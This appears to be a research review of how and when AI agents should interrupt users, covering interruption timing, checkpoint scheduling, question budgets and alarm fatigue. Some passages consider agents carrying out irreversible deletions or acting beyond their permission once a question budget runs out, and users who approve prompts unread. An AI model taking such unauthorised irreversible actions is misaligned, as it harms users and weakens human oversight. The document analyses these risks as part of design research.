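| Boundary with least effort | 2.06 seconds | 1.69 | 3.02 |
| Random | 5.66 seconds | 2.35 | 2.17 |
| Boundary with most effort | 6.69 seconds | 2.07 | 1.85 |
| No interruption | – | 1.26 | 4.02 |

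The differences in time to resume were reliable, but those in annoyance narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Iqbal and Bailey's conclusion that good timing "consistently" reduced annoyance is therefore a little too strong for a study of 12 people.

Timing affected resumption in Iqbal and Bailey's experiment but not in Adamczyk and Bailey's earlier one. Adamczyk and Bailey suggest that their logs were too coarse because they recorded whole seconds, but such logs should still have shown a difference of 4 seconds. A likelier reason is that they stopped the clock when the person brought the original window back into view, while Iqbal and Bailey waited for the first action that advanced the task. Someone can reopen a document at once but take longer to start working on it again, and the earlier measure would miss that delay.

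Neither experiment tested the exception for last steps. In both, some of the "best" moments came just before the person had to save a file, which is when the memory model predicts forgetting. Both experiments measured time and feelings, but not whether anyone forgot to save.

In the ratings of respect, the same interruption seemed considerate or inconsiderate depending on a few seconds' difference in its timing, so some of the resentment people feel towards an agent's questions may be about when they arrive. However, the ratings measured respect rather than trust, and people gave the highest rating to software that didn't interrupt them at all.

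### Who should choose the moment?

In the late 1990s, McFarlane compared four ways for a system to interrupt. An immediate interruption requires a response at once. In a negotiated interruption, the system announces that it has something and the person chooses when to attend to it. In a mediated interruption, software chooses the moment by estimating when the person can best be disturbed, as LookOut did when it waited for the user to finish reading. Scheduled interruptions come at times arranged in advance, such as every half hour.

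None of the four was best on every measure, but people performed well when they could negotiate. Altmann and Trafton suggest that this control lets people interleave the two tasks with less disruption. The user with the budget can see that she has one row left, which the folder agent may be unable to detect. But she may also put off the question for an hour while the agent sits idle. This delay matters little unless all the agent's remaining work depends on her answer.

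A mediated interruption requires an estimate of how much it would disturb this person now. Horvitz and Apacible proposed in 2003 that a system could learn this cost for each user from signs such as computer activity and calendar entries. Because the system can't be certain what the person is doing, it has to use an expected cost, calculated in the same way as expected utility. For example, if the system is 80% sure that the user is at a low-effort boundary and otherwise assumes the worst, the times in the table give an expected resumption lag of 0.8 × 2.06 + 0.2 × 6.69, or about 3.0 seconds. If it is only 30% sure, the expected lag is 5.3 seconds. In Horvitz's utility model, this lag would be one part of the cost of asking, along with the annoyance and the time needed to answer.

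In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) describe a system that looks for breakpoints in a user's actions without needing to be told what the task is. It distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint, which they illustrate with programming. A fine breakpoint comes when a programmer stops editing code and starts to compile it, a medium one when she moves to another source file in the same project, and a coarse one when she leaves the project to use a media player. In their earlier experiments, interruptions at coarser breakpoints were less disruptive. But coarse breakpoints are presumably rarer, so a question that waits for one may arrive late. In Oasis, the interrupting program specifies which size to wait for.

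In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007), statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the three sizes of breakpoint apart. Waiting for a breakpoint still reduced frustration, so an agent that recognises only that the user has finished something could still avoid many of the worst moments to interrupt.

Waiting for one of the best moments to interrupt would also delay the agent very little. In the 2005 experiment, these moments were on average a few seconds from the others, and waiting for one saved the person 3.6 seconds compared with being interrupted at a random moment. Unless a question is urgent, a few seconds of the agent's time should matter less than a few seconds of a person's concentration.

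### Do interrupted people take longer?

A resumption lag of a few seconds doesn't necessarily delay the whole task, since people can make up the time. Experiments on total time have had conflicting results. Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions during short tasks, such as adding and reading comprehension, with interruptions between them. According to the Oasis paper, interrupting people during a task made them take up to 27% longer, commit up to twice as many errors and feel up to twice as anxious.

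Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) got a quite different result in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. Their 48 participants, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager back from holiday who had to answer 12 emails quickly, correctly and politely. Each did this three times, once without interruption. In the other two rounds, a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The supervisor's questions were about staffing in one round and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

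Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, people in the study took 22.77 minutes without interruptions, 20.31 minutes with questions on the same topic and 20.60 minutes with unrelated ones. Spelling errors and politeness didn't differ between rounds. The emails averaged 29.2 words when people were answering questions on the same topic, compared with 31.5.

People worked faster when interrupted, but they also felt more stressed. Their average stress rating on a 20-point scale rose from 6.9 to 9.5 with same-topic questions and 9.1 with unrelated ones. Frustration, effort and time pressure rose too. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they will lose. People who scored high on openness to new experience coped faster than others. The researchers were surprised that people with a strong need for structure did too. Together these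 two traits explained only 14% of the variation.

The interrupted participants finished sooner only if the time they spent answering the supervisor is excluded. There were roughly ten interruptions in a round, so each would have had to take less than about 15 seconds for them to finish sooner overall, and working out an order of hot dogs probably takes longer than that. "No loss of quality" is also a narrow claim, because the researchers counted typing and spelling errors and polite phrases but did not measure whether the emails gave the right answers.

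In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress* (2010), Conard and Marsh gave 110 undergraduates a jigsaw puzzle and interrupted some of them with a word search. Uninterrupted students were 26% faster than students with one interruption and 30% faster than students with several. Despite the paper's title, students with several interruptions reported more stress than those with none, though stress was low in both groups.

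The two teams may have counted time differently, which could explain the conflict. It's unclear from Conard and Marsh's abstract whether their totals include the word search. If they do, much of the slowdown may be the time students spent looking for words. Resumption lag alone can't explain the slowdown. Even a lag of 7 seconds, longer than the worst average in Iqbal and Bailey's table, would account for a 26% gap only if the whole jigsaw took less than half a minute. Students interrupted several times were also not significantly slower than students interrupted once, which is hard to explain if every return to the puzzle added substantial time.

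The tasks also differ. Someone in a hurry can write a shorter email but can't leave pieces out of a jigsaw. A half-written email also shows its author where she stopped, while someone doing a jigsaw may have to remember the shape of the piece she was looking for. In that case, the memory model would predict a longer resumption lag for the jigsaw. *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers, 2019) notes that research has found interruptions both harmful and beneficial, partly because of differences in their timing.

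For someone designing an agent, the rise in stress is the more useful finding. A company that measured only how long its staff took to finish their own work could conclude that an agent's questions had no effect on them, when the staff were compensating by working harder. Mark and colleagues saw the rise in stress after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work, and they don't know whether people would adapt or feel worse over time.

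### The 23-minute claim

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* reports that people took 22.77 minutes to answer all 12 emails when nobody interrupted them. That is the closest number in the paper to the recovery time of about 23 minutes that popular articles often cite, many of them crediting Mark's research. The paper reports no such recovery time. A 23-minute recovery would not fit the experiment, since ten interruptions would then have added almost four hours to a task that people finished in about 20 minutes.

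Similar figures do appear in research papers. In the Oasis paper, Iqbal and Bailey say that people take 10 to 25 minutes to recover from an interruption and resume what they were doing. They cite three earlier works, at least one of them a field study of computer users. But their own experiment five years earlier had measured resumption lags of 2 to 7 seconds.

The laboratory and office figures probably measure different things. In the laboratory, people go straight back to the original task when the interruption ends, and researchers time how long they take to act. In an office, someone who takes a phone call may then answer an email and speak to a colleague before she returns to her report. She can easily be away for 20 minutes, but she spends most of that time on other things, some of them useful, rather than on remembering the report. A designer who assumed that every question took 23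 minutes of the user's time would almost never let an agent ask one. Long absences still matter if a question sets off a chain of other distractions, which experiments that send people straight back to work can't detect.

### When the user is waiting for an agent

In all these experiments, an unrelated task interrupts someone's work. A person who has delegated work to an agent may instead be watching the agent or doing something else. If she is doing something else, a question from the agent interrupts one of her tasks to help with another.

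Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied what people do while an agent works for a minute or so. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But the participants found the agents' running commentary hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven reported turning to their phones or social media. They couldn't plan around the wait, because an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

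The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat next to the agent's main window. It points out decisions the agent made that the user never specified, suggests ideas to explore, and answers questions without changing the work in progress. Sixteen people each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web tools with a coding agent and half generated videos. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute in both conditions.

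| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Feeling of progress during the wait (1 to 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The ratings are medians. Sidecar kept people involved in their task, but they found it more demanding. Some of the extra effort went into thinking about the problem, which they welcomed, and some into interpreting suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing.

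People who left to do other work still kept part of their attention on the agent, because it might finish, stall or need something at any moment. One participant said of this constant checking that "your vigilance is everywhere". Pu and colleagues argue that these waits don't fit well with the usual account of interruptions, in which attention moves from one task to another and the main burden comes on return.

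Altmann and Trafton's model may explain why this is tiring. To remember to check on the agent, a person has to keep retrieving that goal. Each retrieval makes the goal more active, and so more likely to intrude on whatever else she is doing. If an external cue reliably alerted her when the agent needed her, she could stop rehearsing the goal. This is an inference from the model, because Pu and colleagues didn't measure resumption lag or the effect of notifications. Their study was also short, and five participants said that novelty influenced how much they used Sidecar.

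Six participants used Sidecar to discover decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. Without it, one coding participant didn't understand what the agent was building until they saw the finished interface. Suggestions worked best when they concerned the agent's current work or the user's next instruction. Even a person who is only waiting has limited attention to spare, and suggestions became a burden when they reached further ahead or came too quickly. One participant was still following up one suggestion when the next appeared, and described being caught in a "loop" of thinking ahead.

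How much an agent's question disrupts a user depends heavily on whether she is still watching. If she is, it interrupts little except her waiting. If she has gone back to working on her budget, she first has to recall what she wanted from the agent, and if she only half remembers her instruction, she may approve the wrong thing. After answering, she has to recall what she was doing in the budget. The time this takes is the resumption lag that the older experiments measured.

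The requirement that a cue be present both before and after the interruption suggests that the agent's question should show something the user had in front of her when she handed over the work. This could be her own words, "tidy the project folder", along with the file in question. Even an accurate new summary from the agent might remind her of less.

This is also a reason for the agent to ask early where it can. In the first seconds after sending an instruction, the user still has the goal in mind and probably hasn't started anything else. If the folder agent lists the files and their owners before it begins to sort them, it can ask about the colleague's spreadsheet while the user is still looking at the screen.

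## How often should an agent stop during a long task, and which questions are worth asking?

An agent that asks questions early can learn what the user wants, but those questions won't catch mistakes it makes later. If the folder agent misreads a date at its second step, it may file two hundred reports under the wrong year before anyone looks. The user could prevent this by checking every step, but then she would have little reason to use an agent.

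Horvitz's model covers a single decision to act or ask, but an agent on a long task has to spread its pauses over many steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to place confirmations so that the whole task takes as little time as possible.

### How people check an agent's work

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use the commercial agents Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Each person supervised five tasks: planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and making soup in the video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the finished result of the others, which is all that most agents asked users to check at the time.

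Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One said the result was so far from what they had wanted that the whole run was a waste of time. But checking every step didn't appeal either, and another participant said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself". ChatGPT Agent let users take control at any moment, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look.

When something went wrong, participants usually went through the same four stages. They compared the final screen with what they had expected (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error (diagnosis). Then they told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated everything from that step onwards (redo).

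Participants had to diagnose errors carefully because the agent's list of its actions was often wrong. In one case, the list recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July. Participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 runs. In two of these, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, so it was debatable whether it had made an error.

### The expected time of a schedule

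In the model, each step has a known probability of going right. Once a step goes wrong, every later step counts as wrong until the user intervenes. The user can check after any step and must check after the last one.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

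where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The costs are:

- c, the time to confirm that the work so far is right
- d, the time to inspect one step when looking for an error
- f, the time to tell the agent how to fix the error
- r, the time the agent takes to redo one step.

V(j) is the expected time remaining after the user confirms step j, if the agent places all later checks optimally. V(i) is therefore the smallest T(i, j) over every step j where the next check could go.

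Every check takes time c. If there was no error, only the rest of the task remains. If the first error was at step m, the user inspects each step up to m, explains the fix and waits for the agent to redo steps m to j. She has now confirmed only the steps before m, since the agent could get the redone steps wrong again. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time wherever the checks are.

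P(no error) is the product of the success probabilities of steps i + 1 to j. P(first error at m) is the product of the success probabilities of steps i + 1 to m − 1 and the probability that step m fails.

The formula is recursive because the value of a check now depends on where the later checks will be. Dynamic programming handles this by solving the end of the task first, where no choices remain, and then using each answer to solve the stretch before it.

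### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps whose success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take 1 unit of time. They leave out f when comparing schedules because the user has to explain each fix no matter when the checks happen.

Once the user has confirmed step 5, nothing remains, so V(5) = 0. From step 4, the only option is to check after step 5. That takes 1 unit. There is also a 15% chance of an error, which takes 1 unit to inspect and 1 to redo, and leaves the user where she was:

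V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.30 ÷ 0.85 = 1.53

From step 3, the agent could ask for checks after steps 4 and 5, which would take 3.06 units on average. Asking for a single check after step 5 would take 2.39, so V(3) = 2.39. Repeating this comparison for each earlier point gives the full schedule.

| Steps confirmed so far | Best place for the next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
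| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 1 and 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 to 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 1 to 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

If all goes well, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. (Zhou and colleagues seem to number each starting point by the agent's next step, so "state 1" is the point before step 1.) Checking after every step would take 9.0 units on average, and checking only at the end would take 9.7.

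The first check covers two steps and the second covers three because the early steps are less reliable. The chance that steps 1 and 2 both go right is only 49%, while the chance that steps 3, 4 and 5 all go right is 65%. An error at step 1 also does the most damage if left uncorrected, because the agent would build four more steps on it. If the user finds at the first check that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check comes after step 3, so she sees the second attempt at step 2 fairly soon.

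The same pattern appears in a longer simulation of a 16-step task, where steps 6 to 9 succeed 75% of the time and the others 90% or 95%. The best schedule has more checks among steps 6 to 9. When the researchers gave all 16 steps the same success rate, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step if that rate was 70% or lower, and only one check, at the end, if it was 99%.

The best schedule also depends on how much each check burdens the user. Suppose she has gone back to her travel budget, so each check also adds a resumption lag. If the burden of a check rises from 1 unit to 4 in the five-step example, and nothing else changes, the best schedule is a single check at the end.

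### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and Overcooked, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. In each of these runs, the researchers planted one error copied from a real failure, such as taking a tomato instead of an onion. Participants also did one run without an error, so that they couldn't assume every run had one.

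With intermediate checks, the average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their flow. Each confirmation took 38% less time than with a single check at the end, because participants had fewer steps to think about.

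The time saved depended heavily on where the error occurred. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The overall figure of 13.54% therefore depends partly on the mix of error positions the researchers chose.

Planting exactly one error was reasonable on average. At the success rates the researchers assumed, 87.5% to 93% per step, an agent would make about one error per run if steps failed independently. But roughly a third of runs would contain no errors, and in those the extra checks would only take up time. Other runs would contain two or more. The assumed rates also reflect the agents of the time. The researchers cite benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often completed only 30% to 60% of tasks. A more reliable agent would need fewer intermediate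 checks, and its users might like them less.

Participants tried only one alternative, a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues say that existing agents worked this way and that more conditions would have made the study unwieldy. They compared their schedules with randomly placed checks only in simulations, where the model's schedule was slightly better than random checks at the best frequency. This suggests that when all the steps are about equally reliable, the number of checks matters much more than their positions. The study is therefore better evidence for checking partway through than for using this model to decide when to check.

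The agent's work took up about 78% of the average completion time, while users spent 13% confirming and 9% diagnosing errors. Much of the benefit came from the agent repeating less work, so users waited less. Participants had nothing else to do while they waited, so the results apply most directly to people who stay and watch. For someone who has turned to another task, the agent's running time matters less and each check is more disruptive.

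The model also assumes that users never miss an error when they check and that an agent never notices its own mistake. The eight people in the first study sometimes missed errors, and in three Overcooked runs they overlooked an error because they expected the agent to fix it later.

The model minimises time, but the fastest schedule may not be the one that makes users trust the agent. Zhou and colleagues asked participants which schedule they preferred, but didn't measure their trust or whether they relied on the agent when they should. Participants wanted frequent checks on tasks they thought important or difficult, such as planning a trip, and few on trivial ones, such as buying groceries. But agents often failed at the grocery task, so the model's schedule included frequent checks for it. The researchers acknowledge that such checks may feel disruptive to a user who expects an easy task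 to go well.

### When a step can't be undone

In the formula, the worst that can happen after an error is that the agent has to redo some work. This isn't true if a step permanently deletes a file or sends an email to the wrong person.

Suppose step 3 in the example is a permanent deletion, and deleting the wrong files is a loss of 100 units to the user. Without any checks before it, the deletion has a 56% chance of being wrong, because it could go wrong itself or follow from an error in step 1 or 2. The check after step 2 reduces this to 10%, the chance that step 3 itself goes wrong. Adding the loss to the penalty for redoing step 3 would helpfully make the model more likely to place a check just before that step.

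But no later check can remove the remaining 10%, because the files would already be gone. The expected loss is 10 units, more than the whole task was expected to take. To prevent it, the agent has to show the user the proposed deletion before carrying it out, which is well worth doing if it takes 1 unit. Even if the user missed one wrong deletion in eight, roughly the rate at which people missed errors in the first study, the expected loss would fall to 1.25 units.

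An irreversible step therefore needs confirmation before the agent takes it, whereas the model schedules checks of work the agent has already done. Zhou and colleagues suggest two extensions for future work: adding money, emotional costs and risks to the cost of an error, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. The second is safer if the reliability estimate might be wrong. If the agent archives files instead of deleting them, the step becomes reversible and the ordinary schedule applies.

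### What a question costs

Confirmations catch an agent's mistakes, but an agent may also need information that only the user has. Tang and colleagues proposed a budget for such interruptions on theoretical grounds. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested such budgets on eight language models.

Their budget limits how many optional requests an agent can send the user during a task, including clarifications, confirmations and suggestions. The agent doesn't have to use the whole budget. Once the budget is used up, the software blocks further optional requests and tells the agent to carry on with the information it has.

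A limit of this kind treats every question alike, so Zhang and colleagues also defined an attention cost. Each question costs 1 unit, plus up to 1 unit for being hard to read and up to 1 unit for being avoidable:

attention cost = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

A language model scores readability from 0 to 20, taking into account whether the message is clear and short, asks for one thing and is easy to answer. It scores value from 0 to 10. A question is valuable if the agent needs the answer, doesn't have it and can't look it up, and the user can supply it. The scorer doesn't see the user's reply, so a sensible question doesn't lose points if the answer turns out to be useless.

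Suppose the folder agent asks, "Which of these two reports is the final one?" If the question scores 18 for readability and 9 for value, its penalty is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. Later, the agent sends a paragraph of file-system jargon that ends by asking when the user last edited a document, which it could have looked up. If that question scores 8 for readability and 1 for value, its penalty is 1 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.5 units, slightly more than the total for two questions like the first.

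Zhang and colleagues tested whether the measure matches people's judgments by having two professional annotators compare pairs of conversations. In 60 pairs, the two conversations had the same number of questions but different attention costs. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone matched their judgments almost as often, at 73.6%. The readability score matched them 57.3% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

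This suggests that people mind needless questions more than clumsy ones. However, the paired conversations differed much more in value than in readability, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect of readability. The annotators were also reading transcripts of other people's conversations, so the questions didn't interrupt their own work. The attention cost has no term for timing, so it is the same whether the user is watching the agent or halfway through copying a fare into her budget.

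### What happens when agents can ask less?

Zhang and colleagues tested the budgets on customer-service tasks for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company, and on an online shopping task. Another language model played the customer. It opened with a vague request and gave details only when the agent asked for them. In the shopping task, for example, it might open with "Find me milks & creams" and leave out the package size, dietary requirements and price limit.

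Agents that could ask without a budget sent an average of 2.84 optional requests per task. The table compares them with agents on a budget. Task reward is the benchmark's score for how well the agent did the task.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes budgets look better than they are. Agents that never asked an optional question still earned 35.4 points out of 100, which is 72% of the 49.4 points earned by agents that asked freely. A budget of one question kept only about half of the 14 points that asking added.

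A budget can still be worthwhile because the extra questions helped less. Models that could ask freely gained an average of 3.5 points of reward per unit of user attention, but the questions beyond a budget of three added only 1.8 points per unit. Whether those questions are worth asking depends on how much the user values her attention compared with the result. Someone changing an international flight could reasonably want a different budget from someone choosing milk.

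Telling agents to ask sparingly worked less well than a fixed limit, reducing the demand on attention by only 16%. Agents with a fixed limit put slightly more into each message, since the limit applied to messages rather than individual questions. But agents limited to one message still asked 68% fewer individual questions, so bundling explains little of the limit's effect on attention.

Some models gained much more from asking than others. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues valued each unit of attention at three points of reward, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a budget of two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. These results suggest that weaker agents should get fewer opportunities to ask for help than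 stronger ones.

The main reason for caution is that the customers are simulated, so they don't get annoyed or answer carelessly when they are busy. The results also depend on how readily customers volunteer information. In a smaller test with customers who followed the benchmark's original instructions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra demanded less of the customer's attention even without a budget. Budgets still reduced that demand, but Zhang and colleagues say they don't know which kind of customer is more realistic. The reduction was also much smaller on research tasks, where the customer held up to 20 clues. On those tasks, budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on attention by an average of 16% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points.

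### Choosing which questions to ask

A limit caps the number of questions an agent can ask, but the agent still has to choose them. Zhang and colleagues adapted the value-of-information rule from Dong and colleagues, which compares the expected benefit of an answer with the burden of asking. Under the same limit and with equal demand on the user's attention, three GPT models earned 4.6 fewer points of reward with the adapted rule than without it. Among the questions that passed the rule, its estimates of value did not correlate with the scorer's.

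This is not a fair test of the original rule, because the adapted version estimated how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about what the user needed, not how much it would improve the outcome. Still, it looks like another case of poor estimates undermining a sensible rule.

In a second method, which worked better, the agent checks each draft question against a record of everything the user has told it, then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. With the same budget, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. The review removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more.

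Without the record of the user's answers, the review removed good and bad questions at about the same rate. In one comparison on the telecoms tasks, GPT-6 Astra repeated questions about the customer's phone line in 36% of cases without a lasting record and in 1% with one.

In the shopping task, the review also blocked useful questions. If a product page listed the available waist sizes, the agent sometimes treated the customer's size as known and blocked the question. Almost 95% of the blocked questions in that task were about requirements the customer had but hadn't yet mentioned. Zhang and colleagues then required the agent to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the customer. This raised the reward from 40.0 to 45.2 in a test with three GPT models. The change appeared to lower the reward in early tests on the retail tasks, so they used it only for shopping.

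The attention cost doesn't reflect this kind of mistake, because it is calculated only from the questions an agent asks. The shopping customers had an average of 7.1 hidden requirements, and even agents that could ask freely discovered only 31% of them, so asking too little was a bigger problem for these agents than asking too much.

### Requests that don't count towards the budget

Zhang and colleagues exempted any request that the company's written policy required, such as checking a customer's identity or getting approval before changing a booking. Agents on a budget sent about 3.7 of these per task, more than twice their average number of optional requests. The customer has to deal with the exempt requests too, and if each also counts as 1 unit, the reductions in attention cost fall from 73%, 52% and 36% to 38%, 27% and 17%.

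The exemption is still sensible, especially for escalation. When the budget runs out, the software tells the agent to use "reasonable defaults" and its "best judgment". That is good advice for an agent that doesn't know which of two reports to keep, but not for one that lacks permission to delete a file. If escalations counted toward the budget, an agent that had asked three questions about photographs could no longer ask who was allowed to decide about the spreadsheet.

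However, the exemption covers only requests that a written policy explicitly requires. The program that classified requests had instructions to count all others as optional, even useful ones. The shopping task had no written policy, so asking the customer to approve a purchase would normally have used up part of the budget. If the user's company has no rule about deleting other people's files, the folder agent's question about the spreadsheet would also count as optional, and the software could refuse it.

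Mixed messages create another risk, because a message that contains both a required request and an optional one counts as optional. If an agent adds "and should I sort the photographs by date?" to an escalation, the whole message could be refused, so agents should send escalations separately. The classifier also disagreed with human annotators on 9% of the requests in a test sample, and every disagreement affected whether a request counted towards the budget.

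A tight budget may also discourage the confirmations that Zhou and colleagues found useful. With no limit, 76% of optional requests were clarifications, 19% were suggestions and 5% were confirmations. With a budget of one, 94% were clarifications. An agent with only one question left will use it to find out what the user wants, so nobody checks its work partway through. It would be better to schedule confirmations separately, according to how likely and serious errors are, and to apply the budget to clarifications and suggestions.

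Escalations should be exempt from the budget because the agent lacks authority, whether or not a written policy mentions the case. But if the exemption is unlimited, people may stop reading requests that arrive too often. It also moves some of the burden to others, because the budget protects only one user during one task. An administrator might receive escalations from dozens of agents that have each stayed within budget.

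When an agent's budget runs out, a designer could tell it to use defaults for matters the user can easily correct and to leave alone anything it can't undo or has no permission to change, rather than telling it to use its best judgment about everything.

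## What happens when most requests turn out to be needless?

After approving fifty harmless deletions, a user may approve the next one without reading it, even if it would delete a colleague's spreadsheet. A limit on optional questions doesn't prevent this when company policy requires confirmation of every deletion. Designers of alarms for cockpits and control rooms face the same problem, and psychologists have studied it since at least the 1980s.

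Here, a request is needless if a person who reviewed the action carefully would approve it. This definition applies mainly to confirmations, since an escalation can be necessary even when the answer is yes.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly needless requests

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and that the agent asks about 95% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. On average, it asks about 9.5 dangerous actions and 198 harmless ones. Fewer than 5% of its requests concern dangerous actions, although it classifies most actions correctly.

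In general, let b be the proportion of actions that are dangerous, h the proportion of dangerous actions the agent asks about, and f the proportion of harmless actions it asks about. Then

share of requests that matter = b × h ÷ [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call this share the positive predictive value of an alarm. The negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct. In the example, the agent stays silent about 792 harmless actions and an average of 0.5 dangerous ones, so 99.9% of its silences are correct.

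| Agent | Requests per 1,000 actions | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 207.5 | 4.6% |
| Asks about every dangerous action | 208 | 4.8% |
| Asks about only 2% of harmless actions | 29.3 | 32% |
| Takes only 1 dangerous action in 1,000 | 200.8 | 0.5% |

Catching every dangerous action barely changes the share of requests that concern dangerous actions, because there are so few of them. Asking about fewer harmless actions raises that share sevenfold. The last row is more awkward for designers because it shows that if an agent becomes safer but keeps asking as often, each of its requests is less worth reading.

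Reading every request may still be worthwhile. If it takes 20 seconds to read a request properly, the user of the first agent spends 69 minutes to catch 9.5 dangerous actions, or about 7 minutes for each. That is worth it if a dangerous action destroys a day's work, but not if she can undo it in a minute. With the agent that asks about 2% of harmless actions, the time falls to about 1 minute for each dangerous action caught. These figures exclude the resumption lag after every request, and they hold only if she reads as carefully at the end as at the beginning.

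### Compliance and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people's trust in a warning system has two dimensions: compliance when there is an alarm, and reliance on the system's silence when there isn't. He developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), which analyses both how people should respond to warnings and how they do respond.

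According to Meyer's account, as Manzey and colleagues explain it, compliance with alarms should depend on how many alarms are true, and reliance on silence should depend on how many silences are correct. False alarms should therefore weaken only compliance, and missed dangers should weaken only reliance on silence. The user in the example should doubt most of the agent's requests but feel confident when it makes none.

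Permission prompts don't fit this scheme exactly. A person can ignore an alarm by doing nothing, but a paused agent waits for an answer, and the quickest way to dismiss the prompt is to approve it. Examining the action is therefore like complying with an alarm, and approving it unread is like ignoring one. Because both usually end in the same click, a company that records only clicks can't tell them apart, whereas an experimenter who knows which alarms are false can.

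### The cry-wolf effect

People who have experienced many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or stop responding. This is called the cry-wolf effect, and Manzey and colleagues cite Breznitz's 1984 work on it. Breznitz first ran experiments on a simple threat, then studied how false alarms affect fear, protective behaviour and performance on other tasks.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all of them or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), a dissertation that seems to describe the same experiment, Bliss adds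 that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates modestly.

Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 25% of them, she makes the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), compared with 75% if she ignored every alarm. This comparison treats a missed danger and a needless response as equally bad. If a miss is far worse, she should answer every alarm, so answering a random quarter is the wrong choice in both cases.

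Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of reliability with 256 people across four experiments. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies by calculating the difference between two numbers. Meanwhile, an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product and showed a red or green light for each. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

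In the first experiment, 56 students decided whether to send each container for rework without being able to inspect it. By the second half of the session, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all. Students with less reliable alarms used quite different strategies. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to practically all.

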